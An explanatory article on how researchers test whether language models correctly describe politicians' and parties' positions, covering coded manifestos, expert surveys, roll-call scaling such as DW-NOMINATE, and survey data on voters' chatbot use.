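# Measuring how accurately language models describe politicians' policy positions

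## What is being measured, and why it is hard

Voters now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude where candidates and parties stand, and researchers have begun to test whether the answers are right. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text. The tests use records of what parties and politicians favour, which political scientists have compiled over decades. These include coded election programmes, surveys of country specialists, legislative votes and official answers to voter questionnaires. A researcher asks a model about a party or politician and scores the answer against one of these records, which serves as the reference data.

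A single answer can contain most of the difficulties. Suppose a voter asks where Ellen Marsh, an invented state senator running for governor, stands on housing, and the chatbot produces this:

> Marsh supports a cap on yearly rent increases. Housing is the main issue of her campaign. In 2023 she voted for the state's tenant protection bill, and she has been an effective voice for renters.

Suppose also that Marsh's plan exempts every building less than fifteen years old. The answer then contains four claims of different kinds and one omission.

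| Part of the answer | Kind of claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "supports a cap on yearly rent increases" | Position | Her published plan, her questionnaire answers, her votes |
| "the main issue of her campaign" | Salience | The share of her speeches and adverts that deal with housing |
| "voted for the state's tenant protection bill" | Record | The senate's list of who voted which way |
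| "an effective voice for renters" | Evaluation | No outside record settles it |
| No mention of the exemption for newer buildings | Omission | A comparison of the answer with her full plan |

A position is what a politician or party favours or opposes on a stated policy question. Salience is how much attention they give an issue, whichever side they take. Two candidates can each spend half their speeches on immigration and want opposite things, while another can have a firm view on rent caps and never mention them. If most news stories about a politician concern housing, a model may well describe her position on housing as more radical than it is.

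"An effective voice for renters" answers a valence question, which concerns a goal or quality nearly everyone approves of, such as competence or honesty. People disagree about who has it or delivers it. Researchers can still track such descriptions. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign. The traits that the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. But without reference data for traits, researchers can't tell from the shift alone which month's answers were more accurate.

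The omission is also hard to detect. A researcher who scores the answer sentence by sentence will find no errors, since the claims about the rent cap and the vote are both true. But a tenant in a ten-year-old building would still get a false idea of what Marsh's plan does for her. To catch this, someone has to decide beforehand what a complete answer must contain, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

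### Leaning, description and advice

Research on politics and chatbots often fails to separate a model's own political leaning, its descriptions of other people's positions, and its advice on whom to vote for. To measure leaning, researchers typically give a model a political questionnaire and record which statements it endorses. The results can show the direction of a leaning but not an error rate, because there is no reference answer to whether a rent cap is a good idea. There is a reference answer to whether a particular politician supports one, so a model's descriptions of politicians' positions do have an error rate. A model that favours rent caps could describe an opponent's position perfectly, and a model that gives centrist answers could misdescribe politicians on both sides. Leaning might affect the accuracy of descriptions, but the questionnaire can't show whether it does, so this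 has to be tested separately.

*Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) examines ChatGPT and Gemini around that year's European Parliament elections. It reports recommendation scores for the parliament's political groups, which are alliances of national parties. The Greens/European Free Alliance averaged 7.06 and the right-wing Identity and Democracy group 2.78. This large gap reflects the chatbots' advice and perhaps their political leanings, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot could correctly state what the two groups wanted on an issue such as farm subsidies.

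Advice does depend on description, however, because a recommendation has to match a voter's values to a candidate's positions. *Who should I vote for?*, a New York Times article published in the Philadelphia Inquirer during the 2026 primaries, has several examples. Chris Johnson, a Georgia Republican with libertarian views, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It avoided a direct answer at first, then named Brad Raffensperger after Johnson told it to go by the candidates' voting history. The answer sounds like a description, but Johnson was using it to pick a candidate, so any error in how it compared the candidates would have affected his choice. He said he was "not sure that everything was correct."

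A chatbot's description of a candidate can also depend on the voter's own views. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, warned in the same article that chatbots tend to frame candidates' views from the voter's perspective. A test that asks one neutral question, from a user with no stated politics, would miss this. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that an MIT team is studying such variation. The team thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, and was still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

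### How many people ask

Using chatbots for election information is still uncommon in the United States. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults in a mid-October 2026 Pew Research Center survey were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions on issues and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose. That is roughly 6% of all adults asking where candidates stand and 3% asking for help with the choice. Both figures are approximate because the group included only 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

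Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) also found reluctance about advice. In its survey of 1,000 US adults that April, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

British figures are higher, partly because the questions are broader. The best-known figure comes from *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had asked about "UK current affairs or political issues" in the previous four weeks, or 13% of the whole sample. The 13% is better read as an upper limit on the share of voters who used a chatbot to inform their vote, because it also includes people who had asked about a war abroad or a new tax rule. Other writers often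 repeat it as the share itself. When respondents picked their sources of political information from a list, 9% picked chatbots.

Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, in *How AI is shaping elections*, asked UK adults about their sources again in 2026 and found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information. Of the 2,137 respondents, 17.1% reported using AI to find information on a politician and 4.5% to help decide how to vote. Use has very probably grown, though perhaps by less than the doubling in these figures. About 93% of the sample had used a chatbot before, whereas Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that only about half of US adults use them. The countries and questions differ, but the UK sample probably leans towards people at ease with the technology.

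Two polls from just before the May 2026 elections in Britain covered chatbot use during the campaign. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, a survey of 2,005 UK adults conducted with the think tank Demos, found that 20% had used a chatbot or an AI search service for election information, according to Local Government Lawyer. In Scotland, *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, found that 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election. Around one in ten had used one to research party policies, a similar share to learn about candidates or party leaders, and 7% to help decide their vote.

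Even people who discuss politics with chatbots ask about candidates only part of the time. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 study of real conversations, found that users brought up state services, courts, taxation and war as well as parties. They mostly wanted practical help, with information seeking, writing and document processing making up 89.5% of their political messages.

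Many more people see AI-written answers in search results than get news from chatbots. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. The 77% covers searches on every subject, but a voter who searches for a candidate's name may well get a machine-written description without asking for one.

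### Where the answer comes from

A model can arrive at "Marsh supports a rent cap" in three ways, and the difference matters for measurement. It can answer from memory, using only what it learned in training. It can also answer from a source that someone supplies. Before a school board election, for example, Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidate best matched his values. With live search, the software searches the web and selects some pages, and the model writes its answer from those.

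A model can draw on its memory, a supplied text or live search to describe a politician's positions, and each has its own weakness. Its memory includes nothing from after its training data end, and little about people who have rarely been written about. When a person has already found the relevant text and supplied it, the model only has to read it. Live search can fail before the model reads anything, if the pages it returns are out of date or about someone else with the same name.

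Some made-up numbers show why a score for one route says little about another. Suppose a search finds a page that settles the question 60% of the time. The model reads such pages correctly in 95% of cases, and when the search comes up empty it still gets 40% right from memory or by luck. Its overall accuracy is then

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73.

The model would have scored 95% on a test that supplied the right page each time, but the voter gets 73% accuracy. That figure will drop further for any candidate whom the search engine covers badly, even if the model stays the same.

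Evidence from real models supports this, at least for parties. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models short passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties. They scored the answers on whether they were faithful to the passage, added no praise or criticism, and were as confident as the evidence justified. On the German material, the average score was 97% when the passage was clear. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made it vague, and 80% when they added one that contradicted it. The models had the most trouble with the kind of evidence that a web search often returns.

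Peters and colleagues also cite earlier studies of search-based and publicly available systems, whose answers deviated from parties' official positions by 25% to 54%. Those studies used different models and measures, so the gap between 3% and 54% can't be used to estimate how much live search reduces accuracy. Supplying a text also doesn't prevent models from relying on memory. The models in *Polistemics* could draw on outside knowledge, and their failures changed with the party name attached to the passage.

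The same caution applies to a more reassuring result. Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials in which people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as people who used ordinary internet search. The facts came from think-tank reports on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, and nobody had to find out where a candidate stood. The trials also left out the newest generation of chatbots, which typically search the web. They are good evidence that chatbots can teach people about issues, but weak evidence that a chatbot would describe Marsh's positions accurately.

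### Why individuals are harder than parties

*Polistemics* was possible because parties document their positions. The seven German and eight Dutch parties it covers had all answered a voting advice application, a questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with the official answers of parties or candidates. They gave a stance and a written reason for each statement. Most parties of any size also publish an election programme, which researchers can code.

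Individual politicians rarely leave anything that complete. Marsh at least has a voting record in the state senate, but an opponent who has never held office may have only a website with six sentences on it. Johnson told ChatGPT to compare candidates by voting history, which works only for those who have sat in a legislature. There are also many candidates to cover. In California's 2026 primary, 61 people ran for governor, and the ballot also included local contests.

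Politicians also change their minds, and sources lag behind them. If Marsh opposed rent caps in 2019 and supports them now, an answer that reports her old view was once correct but is now wrong. Every entry in the reference data for individuals therefore needs a date. States United, a US organisation that examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states in late 2025 and early 2026, found that questions about candidates frequently produced incomplete answers. Wikipedia was the dominant source for those questions. It is a reasonable source on a sitting senator, but many first-time candidates for a county board have no page there.

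The amount of available evidence also varies between candidates. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Some campaigns have responded by publishing more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. A test based on well-known incumbents, who have plentiful reference data, will therefore tend to overstate how well a model describes their challengers.

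A model can also score well using only a politician's party. If nine in ten of Marsh's party colleagues support rent caps, the answer "supports" will usually be right for any of them. Researchers can measure this effect with a party-only baseline, the score obtained by giving every politician the typical position of his or her party. Here the baseline is 90%, so a score of 91% is almost no evidence that the model has information about individual politicians. Such information would show in its answers about the 10% who break with the party, who are often the politicians voters most need to ask about.

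## Reference data from experts: coded manifestos and expert surveys

A party-only baseline and any test of how well a model describes parties both need a record of where each party stands. Political scientists have built two such records that span many countries and several decades. Trained coders for the Manifesto Project sort the statements in election programmes into policy categories, while country specialists for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey place parties on numbered scales. Both sources cover parties and almost never individual politicians. Their results for the same party can also differ, because coders work from what the party published before an election, while specialists draw on all their knowledge of the party.

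### How coders turn a programme into percentages

Manifesto Project researchers began collecting and coding party programmes in 1979 (Volkens, *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, 2002). By 2024 their data covered 1,373 parties and 849 elections in 67 countries (Caliskan, Huang and colleagues, *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, 2024).

A coder first divides a programme into quasi-sentences, each of which is a whole sentence, or part of one, that makes a single policy statement. The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, which fall into seven domains such as the economy or the political system. The project reports the number of quasi-sentences in each category as a percentage of the programme's total (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, 2011).

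The lecture slides *Day 6* (Benoit, 2012) reproduce the official coding of part of a 1970s New Zealand National Party programme. The coding splits the sentence "National supports a policy of full employment and the dignity of labour" in two, with full employment under Economic Goals and the dignity of labour under Labour Groups: Positive. The preceding clause, which describes unemployment as a waste of productive effort, goes under Productivity. A researcher who wants to measure how much the party wrote about jobs therefore has to know to combine these three categories.

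The percentages measure salience. If 12% of one party's programme and 4% of another's fall under Welfare State Expansion, the first party devoted three times as large a share of its programme to arguing for a larger welfare state. It doesn't necessarily want to spend three times as much on welfare, or even more than the other party.

The scheme's designers chose to count emphasis because they held that parties mostly endorse the same side of an issue and compete by stressing the subjects on which voters trust them. But as Lowe and colleagues point out, the scheme departs from this theory in more than a dozen pairs of opposed categories. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), category 406 covers statements in favour of protectionism and 407 statements against it. Other pairs deal with European integration, the military,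 multiculturalism and the welfare state.

Researchers can infer a position from a pair of opposing categories. If 6% of a programme argues against protectionism and 1% argues for it, the party leans towards free trade. This doesn't work for the 17 categories that Lowe and colleagues list as having no natural opposite in the scheme, including Law and Order, Democracy and Farmers. A low percentage for Farmers might mean that the party opposes farm support, doesn't care about it, or needed the space for something else.

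Environmental protection illustrates the difficulty, since hardly any party declares itself against it. Lowe and colleagues quote a 1988 programme of the Danish Liberal Party, which insisted that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors. A reader can see which side the party would take in a conflict between industry and conservation, but the coding scheme has no category for opposing environmental protection. As a workaround, Lowe and colleagues suggest treating the productivity category as the opposite of the pro-environment categories.

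### From percentages to a left-right score

Most researchers who use the data want a single left-right score. The project's standard index uses 13 categories that it counts as right-wing, such as Free Enterprise and Law and Order, and 13 that it counts as left-wing, such as Market Regulation and Welfare State Expansion. If R is the number of right-wing statements, L the number of left-wing statements and N the total number of statements of any kind, the index is

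(R − L) / N × 100.

The scale runs from −100 to 100, but nearly all programmes fall between −50 and 50 because every programme contains many statements that count for neither side.

Statements that count as neither left-wing nor right-wing pull the index towards zero. A programme of 100 statements, 30 of them right-wing and 10 left-wing, has an index of (30 − 10) / 100 × 100 = 20. If the party adds 100 statements on technology and infrastructure, a category that belongs to neither side, the index falls to (30 − 10) / 200 × 100 = 10. The party appears to have moved halfway to the centre, although it has kept all its right-wing and left-wing statements.

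One remedy is to divide by R + L instead of N, which gives 0.5 both before and after the addition. This has a weakness of its own, though. Any party with no left-wing statements gets the maximum score of 1, whether it made five right-wing statements or 500. Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts:

ln((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)).

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the log ratio defined when one count is zero and makes it more stable when both are small. For the programme above, the log ratio is ln(30.5 / 10.5), or about 1.07. The 100 neutral statements do not affect it.

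| Programme | (R − L) / N × 100 | (R − L) / (R + L) | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 right, 10 left, 60 neutral | 20 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 30 right, 10 left, 160 neutral | 10 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 right, 0 left, 95 neutral | 5 | 1 | 2.40 |
| 50 right, 0 left, 50 neutral | 50 | 1 | 4.62 |

The argument for using a logarithm is that readers notice proportions. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, a party's old programme has 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, and its new one has 50 and 21, a difference nobody would notice. If the counts instead go from 10 and 4 to 10 and 5, the extra sentence is more likely to signal a change of policy. The log ratio changes by about 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

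The log ratio can also mislead. In the table, a party with five right-wing statements and no left-wing ones scores well to the right of a party with 30 and 10, although its score is based on very little text. Lowe and colleagues therefore attach a margin of uncertainty to each score. For counts that are not too small, the variance is roughly 1/(R + 0.5) + 1/(L + 0.5). With 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing statements, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 1.77. This is wide for a programme of 100 statements, and it doesn't account for coding mistakes.

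The choice of formula can decide whether a language model's answer counts as right. If a model reports that the party with the new infrastructure chapter has not changed its left-right position, the answer is wrong under the standard index but correct under the log ratio. Dinas and Gemenis, in *Measuring Parties' Ideological Positions with Manifesto Data*, compared several ways of scoring the same data for Greek parties and criticised the habit of relying on one without checking the others. Däubler and Benoit use a statistical model to estimate how each category relates to left and right, so researchers don't have to fix the two lists of categories in advance.

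Under either formula, a party scores zero when its right-wing and left-wing statements balance, even if it is not at the centre of its country's politics. If every other party writes mostly left-wing statements, a party at zero is on the country's right.

### How far the coding can be trusted

A benchmark that uses these data as its answer key depends on the coders' accuracy, which is hard to check because nearly every programme was coded only once, by a single coder. To test it, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked trained coders to code sample texts that the project had already coded, and compared the results with the project's "gold standard" versions. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

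According to Benoit's slides, 17 coders completed the test on a British text and 12 on a New Zealand one, both already divided into quasi-sentences. The slides also give left-right scores from test coding, with 25.2 for the master coding and a median of 5.96 among the test coders. That gap of about 19 points is roughly a fifth of the range in which nearly all real programmes fall. It is large enough that the text appears clearly right of centre in the master coding but close to neutral in the typical test coder's.

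The main source of error in manifesto coding seems to be how coders assign categories. Coders also divide texts differently, but this has little effect on the final category percentages. In one test, the number of quasi-sentences they produced had a standard deviation of 19. Yet when researchers replaced quasi-sentences with ordinary sentences in 15 programmes, the percentages from the two methods correlated at 0.98 to 0.99.

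A high correlation between percentages can also hide mistakes. *Day 3*, an earlier set of slides (Benoit, 2011), explains that the project's published reliability figure compares a coder's category percentages with those of a master coding, not the codes given to each statement. If a coder puts ten welfare statements under education and ten education statements under welfare, the percentages still match perfectly, although 20 statements are miscoded. This may be harmless for someone who needs only the totals, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the individual codes to test whether a model can classify a single sentence.

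Some published codes look odd. Caliskan and colleagues found that human coders had given no category to the statement "We have cut Income Tax for over 26 million people." Coders had also filed a sentence about missing a target for net migration under opposition to the European Union. The migration code may make sense in context, since coders read the surrounding sentences and the party might have blamed EU rules in the previous one. A model that sees only the isolated sentence lacks that context, so it can disagree with the coder without either being wrong.

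Random miscoding also tends to pull left-right scores towards zero, for left-wing and right-wing programmes alike. Suppose a careless coder takes the earlier programme, with 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing statements, and scatters a fifth of all its statements evenly across the 56 categories. About 4.6 of the 20 misplaced statements land on each side by chance. The coder ends up with roughly 28.6 right-wing and 12.6 left-wing statements, and the index drops from 20 to 16. Real coders tend to confuse related categories, so actual errors won't be this regular. Still, Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, refer to a documented bias towards the centre in manifesto-based measures when researchers compare them with expert surveys. A model that placed parties correctly could then appear to exaggerate the differences between them, because the reference data had placed them too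 close together.

Repeated coding would help, and it need not be expensive. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), large numbers of non-experts coded political texts online, with results comparable to those of experts. When many people code each sentence, a researcher can see which sentences they disagree on and leave those out of a test.

### The trap in "Economic Goals"

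Even when the coding is perfect, a test builder who relies on category names can produce a misleading answer key. Category 408 (per408 in the dataset) is called "Economic Goals", but it is a residual category for general economic statements that fit nowhere more specific. Its name could be mistaken for a measure of how much a party cares about the economy. For example, a promise to restore the economy goes under 408, but an explanation of how the party would do it goes under another category.

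For example, the coded extract from the New Zealand programme's economic chapter has 21 statements about debt, inflation, savings, taxes and jobs. Only four are in category 408 (Economic Goals), including a promise to devote the next government's first three years to rebuilding the economy. Eleven, mostly about inflation, debt and savings, are under Economic Orthodoxy. The plan to use taxes as an incentive is under Incentives, and the plan to consult industry and labour is under Corporatism. The party would have scored higher on Economic Goals if it had described its policies less specifically.

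Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, ran into this problem when they tested language models on eight Japanese and South Korean parties, all of which had percentages near zero in category 408 (economic goals). The models confidently described economic goals as a core priority for parties with detailed economic programmes, which fits the ordinary meaning of the term. Attia and Chudziak excluded the category from their main results, although it made up a tenth of their data. Including it would have counted sensible answers as mistakes.

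Code numbers can also cause errors. In the project's scheme, 108 covers statements in favour of European integration and 110 covers statements against it, but one of Benoit's slides swaps the two. A benchmark with the same error would score every party's stance on Europe backwards, so a model that described those stances perfectly would appear to get nearly all of them wrong.

### The Chapel Hill Expert Survey

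Expert surveys ask specialists directly for parties' positions, so the positions don't have to be inferred from counts. The best known for Europe is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which has run seven times since 1999. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest wave. Between October and December 2024, 609 political scientists who specialise in parties and European integration estimated the positions of 279 parties in 31 countries. The survey covered Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Luxembourg, where too few experts replied.

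The experts place the leadership of each party in their country on numbered scales. For instance, on a new question about the courts, 0 means that the judiciary should be independent and 10 means that the government should have influence over it. A party's published position on a question is the average of the experts' answers. The survey has 609 experts in 31 countries, or about 20 per country, though the number varies.

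Experts don't all give the same answer, and their disagreement helps show what a party's average means. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) provides one file with party averages and another with each expert's answers, so anyone can calculate the spread. Two parties might both average 5 on taxation, one because all the experts put it between 4 and 6, and the other because half put it at 2 and half at 8. The first party is a moderate on taxes, while the second party's average is a position that no expert gave it.

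Such a split can reflect the party's own vagueness. Rovny and colleagues report that placements of radical right parties on economic questions vary widely, and suggest that these parties may be vague on purpose. If a model gives no definite economic position for such a party, that could well be the best available answer, but a test that compares it only with the average placement would count it as a failure.

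The spread also affects how strictly a researcher should mark a model. Suppose 20 experts place a party at 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% margin of error around the average is about 0.7 points, while the typical expert is about 1.2 points from the average. A model that places the party at 7 is outside the margin of error but closer to the average than the typical expert. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the model is meant to replace one expert or the whole panel.

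Researchers who want a placement tied to one election can sometimes use a national expert survey. *Release of the 2024 BES Expert Survey* (Fieldhouse, 2024) describes one that the British Election Study ran from June to August 2024, around that year's general election. Its questions for academics at British universities covered the major parties' positions on immigration, redistribution and the EU, among other things. The response rate was 57%, and 137 academics answered at least some of the questions.

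### Do experts report positions or reputations?

The main objection to expert surveys is that experts may report a party's reputation rather than its positions. A specialist who has long thought of a party as right-wing might place it on the right of every scale without having read its latest programme. Corti and Siraj make the milder point that experts record how they perceive a party's behaviour, which may not match its manifesto.

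The objection is stronger when the survey is used to grade a language model, because models learn from newspapers, encyclopaedias and academic writing, which political scientists also read. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, found that a model's left-right ranking of European parties agreed more closely with the Chapel Hill data than with coded manifestos. They thought that the model's ranking reflected the parties' reputations more than their policies, and that the experts might share its biases. If so, close agreement between the model and the experts shows that the model has learned what informed people believe about parties, but is weaker evidence that those beliefs are true.

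Some evidence for the reliability of expert surveys comes from De la Cerda, Sheppard and Zur, who tested whether experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States use the economic left-right scale in the same way. They used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary parties that every expert places on the same scale. If Danish experts put an imaginary party further right than Chilean experts do, the researchers can correct for that difference in the placements of real parties. The differences were small, and the corrected scores correlated with the raw ones at 0.992.

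This is good evidence that a 7 means much the same thing in different countries, but it doesn't answer the objection about reputation. An imaginary party has no reputation, so experts can only go by the description. They could rate the vignettes consistently and still rely on old impressions when rating a party they know.

The placements themselves are better evidence that experts don't simply follow labels, which would put every radical right party on the economic right. Rovny and colleagues report that in the 2024 data, France's Rassemblement National takes vaguely centre-left economic positions, while Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are on the economic right. Hungary's Fidesz also leans left on economics. The experts evidently separate a party's economic policy from its general image, at least for large parties that people write about a lot. For a small party that few of them follow, they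 may rely mostly on its label.

It can also be useful to let experts consider a party's record. When Corti and Siraj had three language models score the environmental policies in 2024 manifestos, the models rated the parties as greener than the surveyed experts did. Corti and Siraj interpret the gap as the difference between what parties promise and what they do in office. For example, a party might promise clean rivers at each election but weaken the rules protecting them each time it wins. A voter who asks a chatbot where that party stands would probably want to hear about both its promises and its record.

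Expert surveys seem the better reference for a party's general orientation, and manifesto data for what it told voters at a particular election. Where the two disagree, neither is safe to use alone. Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* applies a sensible rule to a similar problem. It uses three sources, including the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, and calls a European party populist only when at least two of them agree.

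### Changes between elections, and individual candidates

Both sources are updated too rarely to follow a campaign. Parties write a programme for each election, and coding it takes more time. The regular Chapel Hill waves have been three to five years apart, with exceptions such as the special wave on the war in Ukraine that the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (2023) ran from April to June of that year, with 217 experts and 274 parties. But if a party changes its position on nuclear power two years after an election, a model's correct answer will usually conflict with the reference data.

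Even across several elections, the sources are less reliable on how parties move than on how they rank relative to each other. Di Leo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the existing measures agree poorly about parties' movement over time. The measures may all place a conservative party to the right of a socialist one and still disagree about whether the conservatives have moved right since the last election. Testing whether a model knows that a party has shifted therefore requires dated evidence of the shift itself, such as a party resolution or a revised policy paper.

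The gap is larger for individual candidates. A manifesto states the positions of the whole party, and the Chapel Hill experts rate the positions of its leadership. The Latin American version of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey also rates presidents, but these are a handful of people who already get plenty of press coverage. Neither source would help to check an answer about Ellen Marsh, the invented state senator with a plan for rent caps. The manifesto coding scheme has no category for rent caps, only broad ones such as Market Regulation.

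## Reference data from behaviour: roll-call votes, donations and candidates' own statements

Ellen Marsh, the invented state senator, has voted on bills, taken campaign donations and published a housing plan, and she may have filled in a questionnaire. Records like these are the main reference data for individual politicians. Each type covers different politicians and measures something different, and the types often imply different positions for the same politician.

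### One vote or many

In a roll-call vote, the legislature records each member's choice by name. A researcher can check a language model's claim against a single vote, such as Marsh's vote for the tenant protection bill. The researcher can also combine hundreds of votes to calculate each legislator's ideal point, which is their estimated location on a policy scale, and test whether the model ranks senators in the same order as their ideal points. An ideal point doesn't show what a legislator thinks about a specific issue such as rent caps.

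An answer key based on roll-call votes has to specify the roll call, because a legislator can vote both for and against the same measure. In early 2019 the US House of Representatives voted more than once on House Joint Resolution 31, which funded the Department of Homeland Security. Voteview, a website that publishes congressional votes and ideal points, lists Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib, two Democrats on their party's left, as voting yes on passage. Both then voted no on the version that negotiators from the House and Senate had agreed on. "Tlaib voted for the resolution" and "Tlaib voted against the resolution" are therefore both defensible.

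### How the spatial model turns votes into positions

The spatial model of voting treats policy as a line and gives each legislator an ideal point on it, the policy she most prefers. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, illustrate it with defence spending. A legislator whose ideal point is $300 billion is less satisfied the further spending is from that amount in either direction, so she prefers $250 billion to $200 billion.

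Each bill has two outcomes, one if it passes and one if it fails, and a legislator usually votes for the closer one. She may sometimes vote the other way, by mistake or as a favour to someone. The model therefore gives a probability of voting yes:

P(yes) = Φ(β × exp(−d²/2) − β × exp(−e²/2)).

Here d is the distance from her ideal point to the yes outcome and e the distance to the no outcome. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The constant β sets how strongly distance affects her vote compared with chance. If both outcomes are equally far away, the two terms cancel and the probability is 0.5.

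DW-NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed, applies this reasoning in reverse. It starts from the recorded votes and estimates the locations that make those votes most probable.

Everson and colleagues give an example with three legislators and two bills. Legislator A votes yes on both, B votes yes and then no, and C votes no on both. Suppose the first bill's yes and no outcomes are at 0.3 and 0.7, the second bill's are at −0.3 and −0.1, and β is 5. For a legislator at 0, the first bill gives 5 × 0.956 − 5 × 0.783, or about 0.87, which Φ converts to a 0.81 probability of voting yes. The table repeats this calculation for both bills at three possible locations and multiplies the results to get the probability of each voting record.

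| Possible location | Yes on bill 1 | Yes on bill 2 | A's record (yes, yes) | B's record (yes, no) | C's record (no, no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.87 | 0.69 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.34 | **0.47** | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.21 | **0.52** |

Of these three locations, the left one best fits A's votes, the centre one B's and the right one C's. But two votes are too few to locate anyone precisely. For example, a location of 0.15 fits B's record about as well as 0 does.

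In a real legislature the locations of the bills are unknown too. The algorithm estimates the bills' locations while keeping the legislators' fixed, then estimates the legislators' locations while keeping the bills' fixed, then adjusts the constants, and repeats the cycle. *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes software for a related version, which stops when each round's estimates correlate at 0.99 or better with the previous round's. By default it leaves out votes in which the losing side has less than 2.5%, since near-unanimous votes give little information about legislators' positions.

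DW-NOMINATE scores run from −1 to 1, with liberals conventionally on the negative side. Across the history of Congress, a single dimension correctly classifies about 83% of votes, and adding a second raises this only to 85%. The second dimension mattered most when parties split internally. During the New Deal, for example, many Southern Democrats voted with liberals on economics and against them on civil rights.

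The constant version of DW-NOMINATE gives each legislator one ideal point for a whole career, so it can't confirm a chatbot's claim that a senator has moved to the right. The version in Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* is the better reference for such a claim because it re-estimates each legislator's position in every two-year Congress.

### Why a rebel from the far wing can look moderate

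The method misplaces a legislator who votes no because a bill doesn't go far enough. If legislator A, whose first two votes placed her on the left, votes against a third bill because she finds it too timid, the model counts her vote as support for the no outcome. That outcome is at 0.5, to the right of the yes outcome at −0.3, and a legislator at −0.8 would vote for it only about 1% of the time. The probability of A's three votes is now 0.007 at −0.8, 0.12 at 0 and 0.08 at 0.8, so this one vote moves her estimated position from the left to the centre.

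Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who entered the House in 2019, supports the Green New Deal and abolishing the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Yet Voteview's roll-call ranking dated January 2026 places her near the middle of the 58 scored Democrats who were new to the House in the 2019–2020 Congress, at 29th from the left. Ilhan Omar is 33rd and Rashida Tlaib is 34th.

Lewis, in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, traces the placements to a few votes. The most important was on a 2019 emergency spending bill, when the four were the only Democrats to vote no, alongside all but three Republicans. They sided with other liberals on far more votes, but most moderate Democrats did too, so those votes fit a moderate location almost as well as a liberal one. Lewis expected the four to move back to the left as the House held more votes that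 divided progressives from the rest of the party. In the 2026 ranking, none of them is higher than 17th.

A researcher who used these scores as an answer key would mark a model wrong for correctly describing Ocasio-Cortez as being on her party's left. The problem also extends beyond four people. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023) estimate in *Ends Against the Middle* that nearly 17% of roll calls in the 2019–2020 House drew opposition from both ends of the spectrum. Across the House and Senate in seven Congresses, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

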